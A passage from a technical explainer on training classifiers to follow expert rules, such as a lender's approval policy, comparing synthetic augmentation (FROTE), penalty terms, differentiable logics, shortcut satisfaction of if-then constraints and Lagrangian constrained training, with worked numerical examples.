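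| Adult | +0.075 ± 0.192 | −0.003 ± 0.007 | +0.012 ± 0.073 | +0.026 ± 0.117 |
| Breast cancer | +0.039 ± 0.102 | −0.006 ± 0.015 | +0.002 ± 0.038 | +0.014 ± 0.098 |
| Splice | +0.035 ± 0.071 | −0.004 ± 0.010 | +0.009 ± 0.036 | +0.032 ± 0.116 |
| Mushroom | +0.024 ± 0.111 | −0.000 ± 0.001 | +0.002 ± 0.027 | +0.018 ± 0.128 |

Logistic regression gained the most agreement on all eight datasets, though only narrowly on Splice and Mushroom. It also lost some F1 on nearly every dataset, as expected from a model that can't adjust its decision boundary only around a rule. For random forests and LightGBM, the average F1 score outside coverage never changed by more than 0.001.

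The trade-off between agreement and F1 varied a lot. Logistic regression gained about 15 points of agreement for each point of F1 it lost on Wine, but only about 4 on Car. If a rule covered 10 percent of real cases, the average changes on Wine would raise a coverage-weighted score by about 1.5 points, while those on Car would lower it by about 1.25. The combined score that Alkan and colleagues report for Car still rose by 2.2 points, because they split the data in a way that makes covered cases more common in the test set.

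Most of the standard deviations for agreement are larger than the average gains, so agreement with a particular rule set may not improve at all or may improve a great deal. The averages are more certain. With 30 independent runs, the standard error on Car would be 0.025 for the gain and 0.006 for the loss, so both averages are more than four standard errors from zero. The spread matters more to a lender with one rule set, because a loss one standard deviation worse than the average on Car would be 0.057.

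The table shows changes, not levels. An average gain of 0.354 could raise a model's agreement from 20 to 55 percent or from 60 to 95 percent, and only the second model might be good enough to deploy.

### How much of the gain comes from synthetic examples

Alkan and colleagues measure these changes relative to the "initial dataset", a term they use both for the original records and for a version they had already modified. They relabelled contradictory records in every experiment except the one that compared keeping, relabelling and dropping them. It is therefore unclear whether the changes include the effect of relabelling.

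In one case, the number of synthetic examples shows which baseline was used. The Contraceptive dataset has 1,473 records and FROTE added examples in batches of 20, so one batch is at least 1.36 percent of the data. With random forests, FROTE added less than 0.05 percent on average. If every batch was full, at most one run in 27 can have kept a batch. Even if agreement had risen from 0 to 1 in each of those runs, the average gain would have been only 0.037, but the reported gain is 0.059. The rest must come from relabelling, so the baseline is the model trained on the original records.

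FROTE added an average of no more than 1.1 percent to the training data for random forests and LightGBM, except for LightGBM on the Adult dataset, where it added 5.9 percent. For logistic regression, it added between 1.1 and 35.6 percent. Tree-based models kept their F1 scores partly because they received so few synthetic examples, and their gains in agreement may come more from relabelling than from those examples. LightGBM on Adult is the best evidence that a tree-based model can take a sizeable addition of synthetic examples without harm.

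Plots of the combined score show the effects of relabelling and adding synthetic examples separately. Adding synthetic examples improved on relabelling alone for all models and datasets, though not in every run. The improvement was larger for logistic regression and when the training data contained fewer covered records.

If the training data contain no covered records, relabelling changes nothing and the whole gain comes from the synthetic examples. If they contain 100 covered records, relabelling provides 100 real examples of the new policy, so synthetic examples interpolated between them add less.

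The combined score still improved with up to 20 rules on the datasets where the researchers could find a conflict-free set that large.

### When to stop adding examples

Past the inflection point described earlier, adding more examples lowers overall performance by more than it raises agreement. Alkan and colleagues don't say how many examples it takes to reach that point. Their plots of a run's progress show the combined score on Adult, so the loss outside coverage can't be seen separately.

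The inflection point depends on the model, the dataset and how much agreement is worth. Suppose the lender saved the model at several stages and tested each version on the same 1,000 applications.

| Synthetic examples added | Agrees with the rule (of 100) | Correct outside coverage (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 810 |
| 100 | 70 | 810 |
| 300 | 88 | 806 |
| 600 | 93 | 796 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 785 |

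If following the rule once is worth one error elsewhere, the lender should stop at 300 examples. If it is worth three errors, 600 is best. Equal weights on the two measures make it worth nine errors here, and 1,000 is then best. FROTE uses equal weights, so it may add far more examples than this lender would want. The lender can still let it run, keep the intermediate models and choose among them afterwards.

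### Scoring a batch on the training data

FROTE decides whether to keep a batch by scoring the retrained model on training data. A model that has memorised its training records can keep predicting them correctly while getting worse on new applicants outside coverage, and the score wouldn't reflect that decline. The random forests in these experiments had trees of at most three levels, so they could memorise little, but the LightGBM models had no such restriction.

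The data used for scoring also grow with each batch that FROTE keeps. Suppose the training set has 100 covered records, and after a first batch of 50 synthetic applicants, the model agrees with the rule on 60 of those records. FROTE keeps the batch. After a second batch, the model agrees on the same 60 records and on all 50 synthetic applicants from the first batch. Agreement is now 110 out of 150, or 73 percent. FROTE compares this with the earlier 60 percent and keeps the second batch, although the model agrees with the rule on no more real applicants than before.

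This problem doesn't directly affect the published results, because Alkan and colleagues set the test data aside before generating any synthetic examples. But a weak test inside the loop can still lead FROTE to keep harmful batches. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37 percent of SMOTE applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it, which lets synthetic examples derived from test cases into the training data.

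*Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting* (2026), which proposes a more cautious way of accepting synthetic records, recommends checking gains on real held-out data and reporting them by subgroup where possible. A lender could hold back a few hundred records from outside the rules' coverage and test the classifier on them after adding each synthetic batch. A lender with no real covered applicants to hold back can write some test cases by hand, with ages on either side of the new limit.

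### Simulated rules and simpler alternatives

The researchers made the rules through random changes, which limits how far the results apply to the loan policy. Lowering an age limit from 30 to 26 changes the decision for a narrow group next to people whom the model already approves. Reversing a comparison can turn "over 30" into "30 or under", which reverses the decision for a large group. Other changes may produce a rule that the model already follows, so there is almost nothing to gain. This mix of rules probably explains part of the large spread between runs. The results don't show how FROTE performs with rules that an expert would write.

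Later work with real users doesn't fill this gap. *AIMEE*, which combines relabelling with synthetic examples in the same way, studied whether people could understand and use rules, but didn't examine how their edits affected the two measures. Lee and Teo measured the effect of people's edits and found that gains for one patient didn't always carry over to others, but they left the neural network unchanged and combined its output with rules.

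All eight datasets are also tables. Alkan and colleagues think similar methods could work for images if rules referred to recognisable segments, but they didn't test this.

Research on SMOTE raises the question of whether simpler methods would work as well. Intharah and colleagues found that in papers proposing a new variant, the variant beats SMOTE in 79 percent of the comparisons that have a winner. But independent studies report that the gains shrink with strong models and well-chosen decision thresholds. In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) found that balancing the classes helped weak classifiers but didn't improve the predictions of strong ones. Sakho and Malherbe compared ten existing methods and two of their own on 13 datasets, and found that leaving the data unchanged was competitive on most of the datasets.

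These studies concern rare classes, where synthetic examples only rearrange information already in the data. FROTE's examples add new information, the rule label, so its gains needn't disappear in the same way. Still, its results look similar, with large gains for logistic regression and small ones for tree-based models.

Resampling can also damage calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, and the damage would not show up in agreement or F1. Suppose 100 applicants outside coverage look the same to the model as the synthetic ones, and 30 of them deserve approval. After the lender adds 20 synthetic approvals, the model estimates their chance of deserving approval as 50 out of 120, or 42 percent. It still rejects all of them, so its predicted classes haven't changed, but the probability is 12 points too high. This error matters if the lender uses the probability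 to set interest rates or to choose cases for manual review.

Intharah and colleagues want new SMOTE variants tested against class weighting, which makes errors on the rare class count for more during training. The equivalent for a rule would be to relabel the records it covers and give them extra weight. Alkan and colleagues compared FROTE with relabelling alone, but not with relabelling plus extra weight. Where covered records exist, extra weight might achieve much of what the synthetic examples do, with no interpolation and far fewer rounds of training. The case for synthetic examples is strongest when the rule covers no existing records, because there is then nothing to weight.

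## Adding a penalty for breaking the rule

Relabelled records and extra weights affect a classifier only through the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. A lender that can edit the loss directly can leave its records alone. It keeps the usual term for errors on historical labels and adds a second term for breaking the rule:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rule}}.$$

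The lender chooses a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ before training. Adding the penalty changes what the algorithm minimises, so this approach doesn't work with a proprietary algorithm that the lender can run but not modify. But the rule term needs no historical labels, so it can include last week's undecided applications. It can also express rules that don't name a single class.

### The loan rule as a loss term

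The loan rule asks for a high approval probability $p(x)$ for every covered applicant. One way to write this is to apply the ordinary log loss to the rule label. With $N$ training records and $\ell$ for the log loss on the historical label, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(p(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{covered}} -\log p(x_i)\right].$$

This is equivalent to adding a copy of each covered record, labelled "approve", with weight $\lambda$. For the 40 applicants aged 27 to 30 whom the lender rejected under the old policy, the loss is lowest when their approval probability is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, provided the model can treat them separately from everyone else. A weight of 1 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a weight of 9 gives 90 percent, the same result as the 360 synthetic approvals calculated earlier.

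The same weight has a different effect with other penalties. The lender could penalise the probability not assigned to approval, $1 - p(x)$, or only the shortfall below one half, $\max(0,\, 0.5 - p(x))$. The table gives the approval probability that minimises the loss for the same 40 applicants.

| Penalty weight | Log penalty | Missing probability | Shortfall below one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
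| 1.5 | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 89% | 50% |

At a weight of 1.5, the model approves these applicants under the log penalty and rejects them under the other two. The shortfall penalty never raises their approval probability above 50 percent, because the penalty is zero from that point on while the old labels still pull the probability down. To get them approved with this penalty, the lender would have to set a higher target than it needs, such as 60 percent, which takes a weight of at least 2.5 to reach.

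### How the weight moves the two measures

Raising the weight lowers accuracy outside coverage when the model can't separate covered applicants from others. Suppose the 40 rejected applicants fall into four groups of ten, and the model can't distinguish each group from certain uncovered applicants. With the log penalty, a group's prediction changes to "approve" once its historical approvals, plus $\lambda$ for each covered applicant, exceed its rejections.

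| Uncovered applicants in the group | Group changes above weight | Extra errors outside coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 8 rejected, 2 approved | 1.6 | 6 |
| 24 rejected, 6 approved | 2.8 | 18 |
| 54 rejected, 6 approved | 5.8 | 48 |

The unedited model agrees with the rule on 60 of the 100 covered applicants and gets 810 of the other 900 right. A penalty weight of 2 changes these figures to 80 and 804, a weight of 4 to 90 and 786, and a weight of 8 to 100 and 738. Each increase in weight adds more errors per extra decision that follows the rule than the increase before it. Going from 4 to 8 is worthwhile only if one more decision that follows the rule is worth at least 4.8 errors elsewhere.

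The lender could also remove the 40 contradictory labels from the task term. Every threshold in the table would then fall by 1, but the trade-off would stay the same because the same models would be available at lower penalty weights.

In this example, a higher weight never reduces agreement. Something similar holds for any model, provided training finds the true minimum of the loss. Let $T_1$ and $R_1$ be the task and rule losses of the best model at weight $\lambda_1$, and $T_2$ and $R_2$ those of the best model at a higher weight $\lambda_2$. Since each model is the best at its own weight,

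$$T_1 + \lambda_1 R_1 \le T_2 + \lambda_1 R_2 \quad\text{and}\quad T_2 + \lambda_2 R_2 \le T_1 + \lambda_2 R_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(R_2 - R_1) \le 0$, so the rule loss can't rise with the weight. The left-hand inequality then implies that the task loss can't fall. Both results are about losses on the training data. Agreement and accuracy on test data can still move the other way, and so can the training losses if training stops before reaching the minimum.

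The effect of the weight also depends on the scale of the two terms. If the lender averages the penalty over the 100 covered applicants instead of dividing it by all 1,000, the penalty becomes ten times as strong, and a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as a weight of 2 did before. For a rule that covers 1 percent of applicants, the factor is 100. A weight copied from another project, or kept after coverage has changed, may therefore be far too strong or too weak.

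### Writing more complex rules as penalties

Some rules combine several conditions on the model's output. Suppose the lender's classifier can approve an application, refer it to a loan officer or reject it. Under a new policy for covered applicants, the probability of rejection must be at most 10 percent, and either approval or referral must have a probability of at least 60 percent.

A differentiable logic translates such a statement into a number that gradient descent can reduce. DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) assigns a penalty of 0 to a true statement and a positive penalty to a false one. It turns $x \le y$ into $\max(x - y,\, 0)$. It adds the penalties of statements joined by "and" and multiplies those of statements joined by "or", so an "or" statement has a penalty of 0 if either side is true.

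Fuzzy logics instead give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and the penalty is 1 minus that degree. The Gödel version takes the lower truth value for "and" and the higher one for "or". The product version uses $ab$ for "and" and $a + b - ab$ for "or", where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values of the two statements. Fuzzy logics usually have no way to compare numbers, so Flinkow and colleagues give $x \le y$ the truth value $1 - \max(x-y,\,0)/(|x|+|y|)$.

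The table shows all three applied to an applicant to whom the classifier gives a 50 percent chance of approval, a 30 percent chance of referral and a 20 percent chance of rejection.

| Part of the policy | DL2 penalty | Gödel truth | Product truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection at most 10% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Approval at least 60% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Referral at least 60% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
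| Approval or referral | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whole policy | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The final penalties are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.35, so a weight that suits one logic won't necessarily suit another. The comparison formulas also scale differently. DL2's penalty for 21,000 ≤ 20,000 is a thousand times its penalty for 21 ≤ 20, while the fuzzy formula gives both the same penalty.

The logics differ in which parts of a rule they push the model to satisfy. In the Gödel version, only the rejection limit affects the penalty here, so a small increase in the probability of approval doesn't lower the penalty unless it also reduces the probability of rejection. In DL2 and the product version, improving either part lowers the penalty, a property known as shadow-lifting.

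### Results with different logics

The 2023 preview by Flinkow and colleagues compared such logics on three image datasets. For clothing images, as described earlier, two of the nine logics made both measures worse. For CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the constraint encodes which classes resemble each other. For example, if the network gives "cat" a probability of at least 10 percent, it must give "dog" at least as much as "frog". All nine logics increased the share of test images that satisfy this constraint, from 48.65 percent to between 52.21 and 90.74 percent. Accuracy was 79.06 percent without any logic and between 74.83 and 79.14 percent with one.

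The third dataset contains German traffic signs. Its constraint requires the total probability for a group of related signs, such as speed limits, to be either very high or very low. Five logics raised constraint accuracy from 49.97 percent to between 74 and 78 percent, while prediction accuracy fell from 89.93 percent to between 85 and 88 percent. Across the three datasets, constraint accuracy rose in 21 of 23 comparisons, and prediction accuracy fell in 21. Most of the losses were small, but the largest was 14 points.

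Flinkow and colleagues chose the weight by training each combination of logic and dataset at a series of weights from 0 to 10. As the weight increased, both accuracies moved up and down. By the argument above, the training losses can't behave this way if they are minimised exactly, so the cause is probably incomplete training, random variation or the difference between loss and accuracy. A lender therefore can't assume that a weight between two tested weights will give results between theirs.

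The best weights on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.4 for DL2 to 10 for the Goguen logic, another fuzzy logic. A poor choice of weight could make a logic that should do badly look better than one that should do well. Shorter training runs didn't reliably show which weight would be best in a full run, so the search took a lot of computation.

In their follow-up, Flinkow and colleagues replaced this search with GradNorm, an algorithm that adjusts the weights during training so that both loss terms train at similar rates. They also searched slightly altered versions of each training image for one that broke the constraint, and trained on that, so they no longer relied on the original images to contain violations.

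Adding the penalty raised the traffic-sign network's rule satisfaction on altered test images from 63.61 percent to between 88.61 and 94.21 percent, while accuracy fell from 98.66 percent to no lower than 98.05 percent. The Łukasiewicz logic ranked first even though it lacks shadow-lifting, so that property wasn't decisive here.

On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy fell from 62.83 percent to between 13 and 19 percent under five of the eight logics, where guessing would give 10 percent. All five of these networks satisfied the constraint on more than 99 percent of randomly altered images. One of them satisfied it on 99.97 percent of those images and on 97.07 percent of images altered to break it. The networks satisfied the constraint without learning which classes resemble each other.

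### Satisfying a rule by making its premise false

An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part, the premise, is false. A network can therefore satisfy "if this looks like a cat, then dog must be at least as likely as frog" by giving "cat" a low probability, even for pictures of cats. Flinkow and colleagues identify this as the cause of the collapse on CIFAR-10. Their 2023 preview had included a constraint for each of the ten classes to prevent it. Ten probabilities that add up to 100 percent can't all be below 10 percent, so at least one premise must hold. But the network can still make most of the premises false by concentrating its probability on a few classes.

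Gradient descent often favours satisfying a rule by lowering the truth value of its premise. In the Reichenbach logic, an implication has the truth value $1 - a + ab$, where $a$ is the truth value of the premise and $b$ that of the conclusion. Its slope is $b - 1$ with respect to the premise and $a$ with respect to the conclusion. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.1, the slopes are −0.9 and 0.5, so lowering the premise increases the implication's truth value almost twice as fast as raising the conclusion. If the premise falls to 0.2 and the conclusion stays at 0.1, lowering the premise is 4.5 times as fast.

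Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the training set and instead supplied the rule that if the network classifies an image as a 9 when it is turned upside down, the original image is a 6. The network could satisfy the rule either by learning to recognise sixes or by no longer classifying upside-down sixes as nines.

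With DL2, the network did the latter. Its rule satisfaction on sixes rose from 27.4 to 91.3 percent, but it never classified a six correctly, and its accuracy on all digits stayed at about 89 percent. It also classified no sixes correctly when trained with four other existing methods.

Li and colleagues' method gives separate weights to the two ways of satisfying the rule, "the premise is false" and "the conclusion is true". The weights add up to 1, and training adjusts them together with the network. The method also replaces the fixed penalty weight with a loss that models how far the network is from satisfying the rule. Overall accuracy rose to 98.8 percent, about as high as with labelled sixes.

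DL2 looks nearly as good on satisfaction rates alone. The difference appears when the rate counts only cases where the premise is true, as it does in these figures, which are calculated from the published results.

| Training | Rule satisfied | Premise true | Conclusion true when premise is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4% | 72.6% | 0% |
| DL2 | 91.3% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.9% | 50.3% | 98% |

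The third column matters as much as the last, because a network could make the premise true for only a few easy images and get all of those right.

Another experiment by Flinkow and colleagues shows that accuracy doesn't always reveal the problem. Its constraint on handwritten digits has two parts, one that applies when the network gives the even digits a total probability of at least 60 percent and one that applies when it gives the odd digits that much. Under four logics, one part applied to every image and the other to none, whatever digit the image showed. These networks satisfied the constraint on more than 99 percent of altered images, and their accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original 91.43 percent. A network can do this by giving 25 percent to "3" and 15 percent to each of the five even digits, because it still predicts a 3 although the even digits total 75 percent.

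The loan rule doesn't have this loophole, because its premise depends only on the applicant's age, income and degree, which the model can't change. For a covered applicant the premise has a truth value of exactly 1, so each standard fuzzy implication reduces to the truth value of the conclusion. If that value is the approval probability $p(x)$, they all give the same penalty, $1 - p(x)$, and the lender doesn't have to choose among them.

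The loophole would return if the network itself determined whether part of the rule's premise was true. For example, a network that both reads scanned certificates and decides applications could satisfy the rule by failing to recognise Master's degrees.

A satisfaction rate over all applicants is misleading even without the loophole, because applicants outside the rule's coverage satisfy the rule automatically. Model-rule agreement avoids both problems when coverage depends only on the input.

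### Searching for violations

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) later restricted premises in the same way in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*. A premise can set lower and upper limits on input features but can't refer to the network's output. The limits define a box of inputs, and during training an algorithm searches the box for the input that breaks the rule most badly. A lender with no records of covered applicants could still train on the rule this way, though the search might spend time on impossible people, such as a 27-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A box also can't express a condition that links two features, such as a loan of less than four times the applicant's income.

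The researchers tested DL2 on a controller for a gliding drone, which predicts where to move the drone's centre of mass. One rule says that if the drone is far above its intended path, the controller must make it pitch down. In cases chosen to make the controller break this rule, training with DL2 raised the share in which it followed the rule from 34 to 98 percent. Its typical prediction error also rose, from 3 to about 6 percent of the output range.

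Enforcing a rule that similar inputs must produce similar outputs increased the error more. Under a fuzzy logic, the satisfaction rate rose from 0 to 94 percent, and the error rose to 18 percent of the range. All the satisfaction rates in this experiment are multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from only 64 test cases.

A failed search for violations doesn't prove that there are none. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) compares such searches with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no violation exists near a given image. The paper also proposes a new logic, QLL, which uses smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum. The table gives averages over five training runs for two constraints. The first is that the model must not confuse clothes with shoes, and the second is that small changes to an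 image must not change the predicted digit.

| Constraint and logic | Accuracy | Search finds no violation | Verifier proves there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes and shoes, no logic | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% |
| Clothes and shoes, DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% |
| Clothes and shoes, QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% |
| Digits, no logic | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digits, Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
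| Digits, QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% |

The paper's introduction gives 97.4 percent instead of 87.2 for QLL on clothes and shoes. The verifier had 30 seconds per image and left some cases undecided, including 36.6 percent of the DL2 cases on clothes and shoes. It left almost none undecided for the Gödel logic on digits, so nearly every image had a violation nearby that the search usually missed.

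Flinkow and colleagues point out that the gradients of DL2 and the fuzzy logics vanish as soon as a constraint holds, so the search has no direction to follow. QLL keeps a gradient even then, but its results still varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points in the verified rate on digits.

The accuracy figures in all these experiments cover every test input, so they don't show how much of the loss falls outside coverage.

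### Setting the strength after training

DeepCTRL, the network that Seo and colleagues built so that users could adjust the rule's strength after training, has two encoders. These are smaller networks that each turn the input into a list of numbers. One is for the data and one for the rule. For each batch of training examples, the method draws a random strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the rule encoder's output by $\alpha$ and the data encoder's output by $1 - \alpha$, joins the two lists, and passes the result to a final block of layers that makes the prediction. The loss uses the same mixture:

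$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rule}} + \rho\,(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}.$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the prediction depends almost entirely on the rule encoder, and the loss almost entirely on the rule. When $\alpha$ is close to 0, they depend instead on the data encoder and the task loss. The user chooses $\alpha$ after training.

The random strengths come from a distribution concentrated at the extremes, with about four draws in five below 0.1 or above 0.9. Drawing them uniformly gave worse results. The factor $\rho$, which corrects for the difference in scale between the two losses, is the rule loss divided by the task loss at the start of training. If these are 20 and 0.5, $\rho$ is 40 and both terms start out equally large.

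In the double-pendulum experiment described earlier, the network receives the angles and speeds of the two arms and predicts their values a tenth of a second later. The rule loss is the size of any predicted increase in energy. The researchers used 18,000 simulated time steps for training, 3,000 for validation and 9,000 for testing.

They then chose the strength that made more than 90 percent of predictions obey the rule on the validation data, which required $\alpha$ above 0.6. On the test data, 80.2 percent of DeepCTRL's predictions obeyed the rule, compared with 71.6 percent for a network with a fixed penalty weight chosen to meet the same target. Both fell well short of the target, so a lender that needs 90 percent agreement should aim higher in validation.

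Like DeepCTRL, the fixed penalties reduced prediction error at all three weights shown (0.01, 0.1 and 1) compared with a network without a rule. Following a rule therefore does not always make predictions worse when the data also follow the rule.

But error on the validation data was lowest at a strength of 0.2, where only about 60 percent of predictions obeyed the rule.

DeepCTRL can also handle rules about how a prediction should change when an input changes. A lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's chance of approval. For each applicant, the method would raise the income slightly, run the network again and penalise any fall in the approval probability. Seo and colleagues used this technique for rules about retail prices and blood pressure, raising those inputs by up to 10 percent.

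The pendulum experiment can't show what happens outside coverage, because its rule applies to every input. For the loan rule, the lender could set a high strength for covered applicants and a strength of 0 for everyone else. Seo and colleagues didn't test this. Some spillover would probably remain, because training on the rule also changes the final layers, which the model uses for both groups.

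## Requiring a level of agreement and optimising the rest

A lender that uses a penalty has to choose the penalty's weight before knowing how much agreement it will produce. The lender could instead state the level of agreement it requires and have the training algorithm find the weight.

### The constrained problem

Let $L_{\text{out}}(\theta)$ be the average loss outside coverage, against historical labels, of a model with parameters $\theta$. Let $L_r(\theta)$ be its average rule loss on the inputs that rule $r$ covers. The lender sets a limit $\epsilon_r$ for each of its $m$ rules and solves

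$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{out}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_r(\theta) \le \epsilon_r, \quad r = 1, \dots, m.$$

If the rule loss is the share of covered applicants on whom the model disagrees with the rule, a limit of 0.05 means at least 95 percent agreement. The limit keeps this meaning when coverage changes or the lender adds another rule, which isn't true of a penalty weight.

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the limits in one expression, with a multiplier $\lambda_r \ge 0$ for each rule:

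$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = L_{\text{out}}(\theta) + \sum_{r} \lambda_r \left(L_r(\theta) - \epsilon_r\right).$$

Suppose an opponent chooses the multipliers to make this total as large as possible. If the model meets every limit, no term in the sum can be positive, so the largest total the opponent can reach is $L_{\text{out}}$. If the model exceeds a limit, the opponent can make the total arbitrarily large by raising that rule's multiplier. The model that minimises the opponent's largest total therefore solves the constrained problem.

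Training alternates between the two sides. One step changes $\theta$ to lower the Lagrangian, and the next adjusts each multiplier:

$$\lambda_r \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_r + \eta\,(L_r(\theta) - \epsilon_r)\right).$$

Suppose the dual step $\eta$ is 2, the limit on disagreement is 0.05, and the model disagrees with the loan rule on 20 percent of covered applicants. The multiplier then rises by 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.30. If disagreement later falls to 3 percent, the multiplier falls by 0.04 at each update, and training can concentrate more on applicants outside coverage.

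Between updates, the multipliers act as penalty weights. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a classifier this way, with one multiplier for each limit on how much the classifier's output may change when someone rewords a text.

If the solution changes smoothly with the limit, the final multiplier also gives the approximate fall in the loss outside coverage per unit increase in the limit. With a multiplier of 0.5, relaxing the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would lower that loss by about 0.005.

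### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. One reason is that there may be no penalty weight that leads to the right solution. They show this by minimising $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. In our setting, $\cos x$ would be the loss outside coverage and $\sin x$ the rule loss.

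As $x$ increases, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the solution is the largest $x$ that the limit allows. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, this is $x = \pi/6$, where the cosine is 0.87. With a fixed penalty, the problem becomes minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. The second derivative, $-\cos x - c \sin x$, is negative between the two ends for every weight $c \ge 0$, so the curve is concave and its lowest point is always at one end.

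| $x$ | $\cos x$ | $\sin x$ (limit 0.5) | Total with $c = 0.58$ | Total with $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\pi/6$ (solution) | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.87 |
| $\pi/2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 2 |

The total is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. Any weight below 1 therefore gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which satisfies the limit by more than necessary, with a higher cosine than the solution. The correct multiplier is $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, or about 0.58, but using it as a fixed weight makes the solution the highest point on the curve.

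Alternating the two kinds of update without damping fails here too, because $x$ either oscillates or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues damped the updates by making the multiplier depend on the current violation as well as the sum of past ones, and recovered the solution at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. This damping is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty on violations.

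A fixed weight can also work if the penalty applies only to the excess over the limit. The minimum of $\cos x + c \max(0, \sin x - 0.5)$ is at $\pi/6$ for any $c$ above 1.73. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties on violations from their criticism. The shortfall penalty in the previous section, which is of this type, held the 40 applicants at exactly 50 percent once its weight was high enough.

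How much the example matters to the lender depends on its model. Logistic regression with log losses is a convex problem, so some fixed weight recovers the constrained solution. For a neural network, such a weight may not exist. The clothing experiment described earlier produced an undominated model that no weighted average would choose.

Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a digit classifier that could use at most half of its connections, and needed seven runs to find a penalty weight that brought it within a percentage point of that target. They also object that a penalty makes a requirement easy to weaken unnoticed. Lowering a weight from 4 to 2 looks like tuning the model, whereas changing a limit from 5 to 20 percent is visibly a change of policy. With either method, a lender can avoid most of this problem by writing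 down its target before training and reporting agreement against it.

### A test with a 70 percent target

For a direct comparison, Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half of them in class 0. They required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70 percent. Like the loan rule, this requirement conflicts with some of the labels. They tried 20 values from 0 to 100, first as penalty weights and then as dual step sizes.

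| Training | Average probability of class 0 | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 1 | 54% | 99.5% |
| Penalty weight 2.15 | 75% | 74% |
| Penalty weight 4.6 | 89% | 50% |
| Lagrangian, 15 of 20 dual steps | 70% | 84% |

No penalty weight met the agreement target. The Lagrangian runs met it with all but the five smallest dual steps, one of which was zero and so never changed the multiplier. The dual step mostly affects how quickly training reaches the target, so many values work.

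The ten-point difference in accuracy is partly due to the grid of penalty weights. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the grid's weights of 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well find a weight that hits the target. The penalised model also satisfies a stricter requirement, 75 percent agreement instead of 70, so the two models aren't compared at the same level of agreement. The experiment is better evidence that the Lagrangian is easier to tune than that it produces better models.

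They also concede that fixed penalties are simple to use and often give adequate results, and that constrained training can oscillate, especially when each update estimates the violation from a small batch of data. They reply that an adequate compromise may still not meet the requirement, and that a penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex. In their timings, updating the multipliers made a training run about 2 to 5 percent longer, which is much less time than repeating the run with a new weight would take. They accept that a model may meet a requirement in training and break it on new data, but point out that penalties have the same weakness.

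### Training on a count

Agreement is a count, which gradient descent can't improve directly. A small change to the model's parameters usually flips no predictions, so the slope of the count is zero almost everywhere. The lender needs a smooth proxy such as the log loss, but limiting the log loss is not equivalent to requiring a level of agreement. Each disagreement has a log loss of at least 0.69, so an average log loss of at most 0.05 × 0.69 = 0.035 guarantees 95 percent agreement. But a model that gives every covered applicant a 90 percent chance of approval always agrees with the rule, and its log loss is 0.105, three times that limit.

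*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) proposes using the proxy only in the step that changes the model, because only that step needs a slope. The multiplier update needs only the constraint's value, so it can use the true count. The real requirement therefore determines how strongly the proxy influences the model.

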